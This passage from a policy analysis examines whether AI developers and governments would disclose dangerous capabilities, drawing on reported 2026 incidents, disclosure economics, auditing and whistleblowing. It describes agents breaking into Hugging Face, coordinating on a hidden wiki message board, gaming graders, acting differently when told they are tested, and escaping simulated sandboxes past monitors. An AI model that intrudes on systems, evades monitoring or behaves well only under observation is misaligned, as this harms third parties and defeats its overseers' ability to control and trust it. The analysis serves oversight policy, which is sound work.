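| July 4–8 | Agents' activity crashes Artifactory, and OpenAI rebuilds it | OpenAI's security team, whose leaders do not grasp the message board's significance |
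| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cannot tell whose agents they are |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, without the attacker's name |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI's security team |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public |

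OpenAI's repair in early July shows that a company may be unable to use what one of its teams knows. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board. The people leading the repair did not know the board existed, although another team had noticed it in May. By July 8, the day OpenAI finished the repair, agents had built a new board.

A legal duty to report would face the same difficulty. Such duties usually begin when the company discovers or becomes aware of an incident. One team at OpenAI had seen part of this incident about eight weeks before the company told anyone outside, but OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have argued in June that the company was not yet aware of anything it had to report.

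Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal, and into an account at another service that OpenAI has not named. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An investigator relying on a company's logs would want to know whether agents with such credentials could have changed the logs.

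OpenAI's August 26 summary gives the date the company told the public, but no date on which it told any government. American officials used their general investigative powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, weeks after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked the agents to do and what the agents did.

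OpenAI also invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Their analysis runs to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the sightings in May, the alert in June or the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own cloud on July 19. OpenAI describes those earlier and later events quite frankly and includes extracts from the agents' reasoning, but readers have to rely mainly on the company's own explanation of why it missed its warnings.

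### What the European Commission asked

The European Commission convened its panel of scientific advisers on October 9 for a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the panel that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

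The Commission's requests cover security, evaluation by outsiders, and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On security, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under investigation. Both had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the office had judged insufficient.

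The Commission also wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. In early December, more than four months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January.

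The AI Act exempts research, and Internal Model 1 was never on the market, so it is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt it. The Commission may have a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that was also involved. Agents running on Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. But OpenAI was running Sol in the same internal test, with reduced safeguards, so it could claim the research exemption for Sol too.

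### Incidents that companies find late

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. On July 30 it announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents. A configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet in tests that were supposed to be simulations.

In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic came across records that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan picked out, and the company found nothing else as serious.

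Anthropic seems to have disclosed these incidents soon after it found them, but it took more than seven months to find the one from January, and found it only because it was collecting records for an outsider. If an authority had asked Anthropic in June for a list of such incidents, it could have received an honest answer that left out all four. Even the final search depends on how well Claude reviews records of Claude's behaviour.

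Government testers can also lose control of a model. In a hacking test that AISI ran in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task.

### How far ahead are the models inside?

A company's best internal model is usually ahead of anything the public can use, because developers have to train and test a model before they release it. Outsiders sometimes learn about such a model from what it has done. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026). The proof showed that OpenAI had a model capable of original mathematics at this level, but nobody outside the company could use the model to find out what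 else it could do.

The summer's incidents give some dates for how long a capability can remain private:

- OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet without permission by May 26. The public learned of it on July 21, eight weeks later.
- A model from the same family as OpenAI's Astra was running in tests on July 19. OpenAI still had not released Astra on August 26, more than five weeks later, partly because it had paused work to review its safety practices.
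- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January. Anthropic reported this on September 9.

These are minimum figures, since a model may have an ability for some time before anyone sees it used. They also come from a few cases that became known because something went wrong, so they may not be typical.

A delay conceals more when progress is faster. According to the think tank IFP, the length of software tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, doubles roughly every seven months. If this trend holds, an internal model that is *t* months ahead of the public one can handle tasks about 2^(*t*/7) times as long. A two-month lead gives a factor of 1.2, and an eight-month lead gives 2.2. If the doubling time fell to one month, a two-month lead would give a factor of 4.

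Progress could speed up in this way if AI took over most of the work of AI research. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders have estimated that this could happen by 2028. IFP finds the evidence of acceleration so far mixed. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models started a faster trend, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP warns that if companies automate their research, the gap between their internal and public models could grow. It does not estimate the size of the gap, and it calls the resulting concentration of power speculative.

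An estimate would require knowing when each internal model first passed a given test, and companies generally don't disclose those dates. IFP wants developers to publish more about how far they have automated their research, and wants Congress to require reports on incidents and on how companies manage the risks. It also proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

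The gap between what customers and staff can do with a company's AI can be larger than the difference between two models, because customers get a model with filters and other restrictions, while staff may run the same model without them. OpenAI tested this after the breach and found that a model attempting hacking tasks could be over 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Examining only the public product would have given a poor idea of what the internal copies might do.

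### What a capability test can prove

Even if a company handed over every result it has, an official would not know the limits of the model's abilities, because a capability evaluation gives only a lower bound.

A model's score depends on the model and on how the testers set it up: the wording of the prompt, the tools it can use, the time it gets to reason, and whether it works alone. Write *S*(*m*, *e*) for the score of model *m* under set-up *e*. The model's real capability is the highest score it could reach under any set-up:

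*C*(*m*) = max *S*(*m*, *e*), taken over all possible *e*.

Testers can try only some of these set-ups, so the best score they see is at most *C*(*m*). A success proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed later if somebody uses a better prompt or better tools.

ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, is a good example. In each of its 898 tasks, a model must turn a real software flaw into a working attack. In results published in May, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks. A cautious reader of those scores might have concluded that these models still could not carry out the hardest attacks.

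But most of the activity came from agents stuck on those 198 tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Once they could share discoveries and divide up the work, they found unknown flaws in real software and broke into another company. The agents responsible also did an unusually large amount of reasoning. The tests had measured agents working separately with limited effort, and did not show what many of them could do together.

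Further training can also bring out new abilities without making a model much bigger. Internal Model 1 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to persist and to work with other agents, and it led the attack. An official who had tested Sol thoroughly, or who knew only the size of each model, would have had little reason to single out Internal Model 1.

Scores can also overstate what a model can do. Most of the agents already had the right answer to their task, because they had worked out from public code how to get it without carrying out the attack. OpenAI's automatic grader would have accepted these answers because it did not check how an agent had found them. A high score is therefore a reliable lower bound on a model's ability only if somebody checks that the model did what the test was meant to measure.

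So tests are much better at helping a shutdown authority justify a shutdown than at helping it rule one out. Officials have strong evidence that a model can carry out a dangerous attack if it does so under supervision, but only some reassurance if it fails. That reassurance grows with the effort the testers made and shrinks as new tools appear. AISI tests with safeguards off, which helps because it removes one reason for failure. Testers would learn more if they could also train the model further, but that requires much deeper access than a company gives its customers.

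### When a model suspects that it is being tested

A test may also mislead if the model recognises that it is, or may be, being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. On December 2, 2026, AISI published a study of how easily monitors can catch a model that does something wrong. The technical account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the results.

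In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In one case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

Mythos can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is, so the 96% figure does not show how often it recognises tests. The figure also does not show how often Mythos has the same thought during ordinary work. If it had the thought just as often there, the thought would not help it tell tests from real tasks. If it almost never did, it could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, though even a model that always recognised a test might behave the same way in both.

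There is some evidence that AI models behave differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the change in Fable 5.2 was large, and it made the model look more honest when it was told of the benchmark.

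For the audits in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how strongly any awareness of being tested had affected the model's choices. In 43% of the audit records, the score was high enough to connect the awareness to a specific choice or action, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, an official cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

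This is mainly a problem for alignment evaluations, which test what a model would choose to do. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, and knowing that it is being tested does not give a model abilities it lacks. Awareness would make a capability score misleading if the model responded by performing below its ability. Neither the 96% figure nor peralice's experiment, which measured cheating rather than skill, is evidence that Mythos did this. But the 96% figure does mean that testers can no longer assume the model is unaware of them, so deliberate underperformance is a possible explanation for a low score, along with a weak prompt or poor tools.

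*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI reran its own July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight.

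Testers have usually dealt with such doubts by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also make plans that testers can't see, although AISI has not reported how often models do so in real use.

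Monitors can also watch what a model does instead of what it writes. AISI had models try to escape simulated test environments while such a monitor watched. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. When it did try, in the environment with the weakest protection, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with 32% for DERWENT and under 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

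## Would a company reveal a capability that could get its system shut down?

Outside tests miss so much that an authority would often have to learn of a dangerous capability from the company that built the model. The company might lose the model by reporting it. But in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument that companies in this position will usually disclose what they know.

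In a simple example, five firms each have one AI model, and the models' danger levels run from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe). Every firm knows its own model's level and can prove it for free. The authority places tighter restrictions on models it believes are more dangerous. If a firm doesn't disclose its model's level, the authority assumes it is the average level among all the undisclosed models.

| Levels still silent | Danger the authority assumes | Who gains by speaking |
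|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | Level 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | Level 4 |
| 5 | 5 | Nobody |

The firms at levels 1 and 2 disclose their levels first, because the authority would otherwise treat them as level 3, the average. The average among the silent firms then rises to 4, so the firm at level 3 does better by disclosing too, and the firm at level 4 follows. The firm at level 5 stays silent, but the authority knows its level because all the others have disclosed theirs. Economists call this process unraveling, and it doesn't depend on any firm's goodwill.

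If AI companies behaved like this, an authority could treat a company's silence as an admission that it has something to hide. In practice, many sellers stay silent without being penalized. Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), a review of research on disclosure, has the reasons for this as one of its main questions.

### Where the argument fails for AI

Unraveling starts with the firms that have least to hide, which have to prove that their models are safe. AI developers have no good way to do that. A company can prove that a model can break into a bank's network by demonstrating it, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model can't. If the firm at level 1 can't show that it isn't at level 5, it gains nothing by disclosing its level, the other four face no pressure to disclose theirs, and the authority keeps treating all five as level 3.

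Disclosure also has to do a firm little harm. Suppose it takes staff time and gives away secrets, which a firm considers as bad as being thought 1.2 levels more dangerous. The firm at level 1 still discloses, which raises the average level of the silent firms to 3.5. The firm at level 2 then discloses too, which raises the average to 4. Disclosing would make the firm at level 3 seem only one level less dangerous, which isn't enough to make up for the harm, so it stays silent, as do the firms at levels 4 and 5.

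The authority must also know that a silent firm has something to report. Asseyer and Weksler point out in *Certification Design with Common Values* that the unraveling argument assumes all sellers know the quality of their own goods. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, worked out in 1985 what happens when outsiders can't be sure that sellers know this.

In an example with ten firms, two at each of five danger levels, only one firm in each pair has measured how dangerous its model is. The five that haven't measured have nothing to report. Of the five that have, those at levels 1, 2 and 3 report their results. Those at levels 4 and 5 stay silent, and outsiders can't tell them from the firms that haven't measured. The seven silent firms' models have an average danger level of 24/7, or about 3.4, so the firm at level 4 would look worse if it reported its result.

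AI developers can often say truthfully that they did not know about a dangerous capability. In June, an official could not have told whether Anthropic was hiding its model's January break-in or had missed it. A rule that punishes companies only for hiding dangers they know about also gives them a reason to test less, so a duty to disclose needs to be paired with a duty to test. If a company has not announced an internal model, the authority may not even know that the model exists.

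A company also has reason to reveal such a capability only if staying silent would hurt it. A buyer who distrusts a silent seller can shop elsewhere, but an authority usually needs evidence before it can restrict a system. The United States has no general law that would let officials stop a model because its developer declined to discuss it.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

For an AI company, a dangerous capability is a sign of technical success as well as bad news, unlike in the five-firm example. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company kept the model from general release and started a programme, Project Glasswing, to help defenders repair them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing".

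Anthropic revealed a dangerous capability in a model it had not released, and no shutdown order followed. The company chose who could use the model and kept it running. Two months after the disclosure, the government issued an order against Anthropic's later models, and a company deciding today whether to reveal such a capability would have to take that order into account.

A warning can also help a competitor. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has found proof of a hazard and a rival deciding whether to speed up its research. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, but the rival also learns that the laboratory may be ahead, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. An advanced laboratory loses more when a rival speeds up, so it keeps quiet more often than a less advanced one.

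Ding's formulas can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose 60% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 50% likely to be advanced. A warning is worth 3.5 units to the laboratory, minus the burden of reporting, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 units. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 units and a less advanced one loses 1.

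Advanced laboratories then report 20% of their dangerous findings, and the others report 30% of theirs. The rival speeds up after 50% of warnings. If a subsidy raises the value of a warning to 4.2, the reporting rates rise to 24% and 36%, but the rival speeds up after 60% of warnings.

So the laboratories that an authority most needs to hear from are the most likely to stay silent. Ding still finds reasons to want warnings. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings always reduce the expected risk of an accident, even though some of them set off a race. This may no longer hold if the laboratory also gets outside rewards for warning. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can make each public warning much less likely to provoke the rival.

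Evidence that real companies react like Ding's rival is limited. OpenAI expanded its own trusted-access programme for cybersecurity soon after Anthropic's April announcement, but it had existed since February, and Ding says public records cannot establish a link. OpenAI has reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

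### How large would a fine have to be?

A law can make silence expensive by punishing it. Suppose that a company would lose an amount *L* if it disclosed a capability, because the authority would then shut the model down. If it conceals the capability, the authority catches it with probability *p*. It then loses the model anyway and pays a fine *F* as well, so concealment costs *p*(*L* + *F*) on average. Honesty is at least as cheap when

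*L* ≤ *p*(*L* + *F*), which means *F* ≥ *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Let *L* be $10 billion, which is three months' revenue for a company with annual sales of $40 billion.

| Chance of getting caught | Smallest fine that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 20% | $40 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion |
| 80% | $2.5 billion |
| 90% | $1.1 billion |

The EU could fine this company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion. That would deter the company from hiding the capability only if it thought it had at least an 89% chance of getting caught. Under California's SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million per violation, the chance would have to be about 99.99%.

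Even these figures are too low if the company can keep selling the model until the authority catches it. If it earns *G* in the meantime, the fine must be larger by *G*. A company that knew it would be caught, but expected to earn $2 billion first, would profit from hiding the capability unless the fine exceeded $2 billion. An early lead could be worth more than that in a market where customers are choosing which AI to build their businesses on.

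The calculation treats a company as caring only about money. Executives may also fear prison, disgrace or the harm itself, and lawsuits can add to the official fine. But executives may underestimate their chance of getting caught, and a company can't pay a fine larger than what it has. Raising the chance of detection is more practical for an authority that can't impose a $40 billion fine.

The authority could also reduce the penalty for companies that report themselves. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a government can get offenders to report themselves by setting the fine for those who come forward slightly below what they would expect to pay, on average, if they kept quiet. An offender still expects to pay about the same as before, so the law deters people just as well, and the government doesn't have to spend money finding those who come forward.

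With a 20% chance of detection and a $1.2 billion fine, concealment would cost the AI company $2.24 billion on average. The company would therefore report the capability if it expected reporting to cost less than that. An authority might keep the cost of reporting below that amount by letting the company keep the model running for a few vetted customers, or by stopping it for a month while the company repaired its safeguards.

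But Kaplow and Shavell were writing about penalties, which a government can set at any level. If a model is so dangerous that it must stay off for good, the authority can't be lenient without leaving the danger in place. It could compensate the company instead, but that would reward companies for building such models. The company would also have to believe the offer, and an official who promises leniency now may not be in office when the company reports the capability.

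### Auditors whom the company does not choose

Checking what companies report is one way to raise the chance of detection. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to trust companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while relying on government bodies to verify their claims. The report also says that California needs to build up its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Private auditors would probably do much of that work, and an experiment in India tested how far a regulator can rely on them.

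Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits of their emissions. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than it would have cost to take the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try another system at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years. At those plants they made four changes:

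- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements
- independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more

The engineers also took readings at some of the plants that had kept the ordinary system, to check how honest it was. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for soot and other fine particles, while the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings for these particles were just under the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the law.

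The new system made such false readings about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from picking better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

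Under the voluntary accord with the White House, six AI companies are to hire their own outside auditors, as the plants in Gujarat's ordinary system did. This matters even if an AI auditor is honest, because the client can also decide what the auditor examines. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, OpenAI excluded an earlier incident, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki, from what METR and Redwood Research could examine when they investigated the Hugging Face breach.

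An authority could assign AI auditors, pay them from a levy on the industry and send a second team to repeat some of their tests. Copying the rest of Gujarat's system would be harder. Engineers there could measure the same pollutants at the same chimney with the same equipment, but two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model. Far fewer people can also test a frontier model than can sample smoke.

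Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it penalized about a tenth of the plants by cutting off their utilities at least once. Accurate reports gave a plant a reason to clean up because the regulator might otherwise disconnect it. AI companies would have less reason to respond to honest auditors if no official could act on the findings.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

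A company can also deceive a regulator that runs its own tests. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected the official emissions test, in which a car runs through a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers while nobody turns the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls in full during the test but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

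American regulators had approved these cars for years when, in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported measurements they had taken while driving some of them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen spent more than a year offering other explanations. In September 2015, when regulators were threatening to withhold approval for its 2016 diesels, it admitted what the software did. By then it had sold the cars for about six years. The affair has since cost the company more than $30 billion in fines, settlements and repairs. A penalty that large would satisfy the honesty condition even if the chance of detection were quite low, so Volkswagen's managers may have thought nobody would ever find out.

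An AI company could hide a capability without writing any special software. It could test its model with a poor prompt, few tools and little time to reason, then truthfully report a low score. It could also train the model to answer badly whenever a question looked like part of a dangerous-capability test. There is no public evidence that any AI company has done this. But in April 2025 Meta entered a public chatbot ranking with an unreleased version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, so a company could realistically give testers a different model from the one its customers use. Meta wanted the tested model to look better than the public one, while a company that feared a shutdown would want it to look less capable.

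The researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring what its cars emitted in ordinary use, which was possible because anyone can rent a car. Outsiders can study a public AI product in much the same way, but they can't study an internal model unless its actions leave traces outside the company.

### What has made AI companies talk

In 2026, OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki, as a message board for tips on how to cheat in their evaluations. Two outside researchers found some 15,000 edits by searching the open web, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026).

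OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such events.

Mowshowitz, who wants disclosure to be compulsory, accepts that later events had already revealed every capability the wiki incident showed. OpenAI would probably not have lost a model by announcing the incident. A company that stays silent when it mostly risks embarrassment seems less likely to speak when doing so would cost it $10 billion.

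After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. The EU requires reports of serious incidents, while no American law required OpenAI to disclose this one. This suggests that legal duties affect what companies disclose, but the report may have arrived only after the press had the story. It is also unclear how far the EU's rules applied. The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines, but not for this kind of event, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

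OpenAI disclosed much more after outsiders exposed the wiki incident. On September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy, along with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. About two weeks later, it said it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. By then several investigations were under way. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened one in September and then served the company with a subpoena. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to say how much the exposure and the investigations each contributed to OpenAI's disclosures.

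The threat of lawsuits has a mixed effect. A company that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to prevent it, and a court can order it to hand over internal documents. But its lawyers may advise staff not to write down what they suspect. Liability also usually begins with an injury someone can trace to the company, which is too late for an authority trying to prevent one.

When a company publicly promises to publish risk assessments, outsiders can notice if they are missing. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing assessments it had publicly committed to, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

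### What investors and rivals find out

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must warn investors about its main risks. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The filing's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

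Such a warning mainly protects a company from shareholders who might later say it misled them. It need not name any model or describe what the model can do, so an official would learn little from a long list of such warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down the danger and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also finds a plainer admission about strategy, in which Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. An authority could learn from this where to look, but not what it would find.

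Rivals have the skill to recognise a dangerous capability and a motive to report it. Amazon, which builds its own models, reported a finding about Fable 5 that got a faster result than any other complaint so far, though Anthropic and the government never agreed on what Amazon had found. Rivals also gain by exaggerating. They can usually test only what a company sells, so they are little help with unreleased models.

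### Employees who speak out

Employees can see internal models, and months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was testing its latest models without watching them closely enough. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. This account comes from a letter by twenty House Democrats, which cites The New York Times and is described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

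At the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Korbak also says he was the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the breach.

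What the three shared, if anything, is unknown. Some of the information at issue reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reasons to keep secret. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says that California law protects employees who raise concerns with the government or inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

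Whistleblower protections are narrow. Ordinary whistleblower laws cover people who report violations of the law, and building a dangerous model may not be illegal. SB 53 goes further, but according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments limited who qualifies. Its special protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found something alarming might not qualify.

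Employees may also have a lot of money at stake. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A company can also work out fairly easily who talked when only a small group has access to a model, as with the prototype that led the Hugging Face attack.

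The public has nevertheless learned a good deal from leaks. Employees were among Reuters' sources on the wiki, and the public would not otherwise know about the ignored warnings. In both cases, reporters published the information after the event. To get it sooner, an authority would need a channel that employees trusted more than the press.

### Leaders who ask for rules

Some AI executives say they want stricter oversight. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea.

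Such leaders may be sincere and still unwilling to act alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to maximum speed. Evenly matched firms both pause if their capabilities are not too far above a safety threshold, but race if they are well past it. The threat of a future race helps keep them slow. But a firm can carry out that threat only if it notices that the other has sped up, so hidden progress would undermine the arrangement. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but that the rest of its plan must apply to the whole industry.

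This is a sensible position for a company that worries about both safety and its competitors. Each developer would lose less from a stop that applied to all of them, because its customers could not move to a rival, so *L* in the honesty condition would be smaller. Executives who ask for common rules could be trying to reduce what a company loses by being honest, or they could be asking for rules they expect to find easy to follow.

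OpenAI's record on SB 53 is consistent with either answer. It opposed the law in 2025, while Anthropic endorsed it. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A week after Constantin's report, OpenAI replied to a letter from Casar. According to the lawmakers, the reply did not mention that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring.

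## Would a government reveal its own AI systems?

A company that hides a dangerous model risks fines and lawsuits, but a government can make its own secrecy lawful. How much a government would reveal probably depends on who is asking. An army or intelligence agency might have to report to a shutdown authority in its own country, a state might have to report to an international body, or two rival states might have to let in each other's inspectors. An agency that reports at home mostly risks delay and embarrassment, but a state that opens its sites to a rival may be helping that rival plan an attack.

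### What the law exempts

The EU AI Act, which gives the European Commission its powers over AI companies, excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (*Article 2*). Under *Recital 24*, the exclusion covers private firms as well as public bodies, so a contractor that builds a targeting system for an army is exempt along with the army. One reason for the exclusion is that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states.

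The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells one model to both banks and an army, the Commission can still ask about the model, but it has no right to see what the army does with it. The boundary is also unclear because, according to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act covers.

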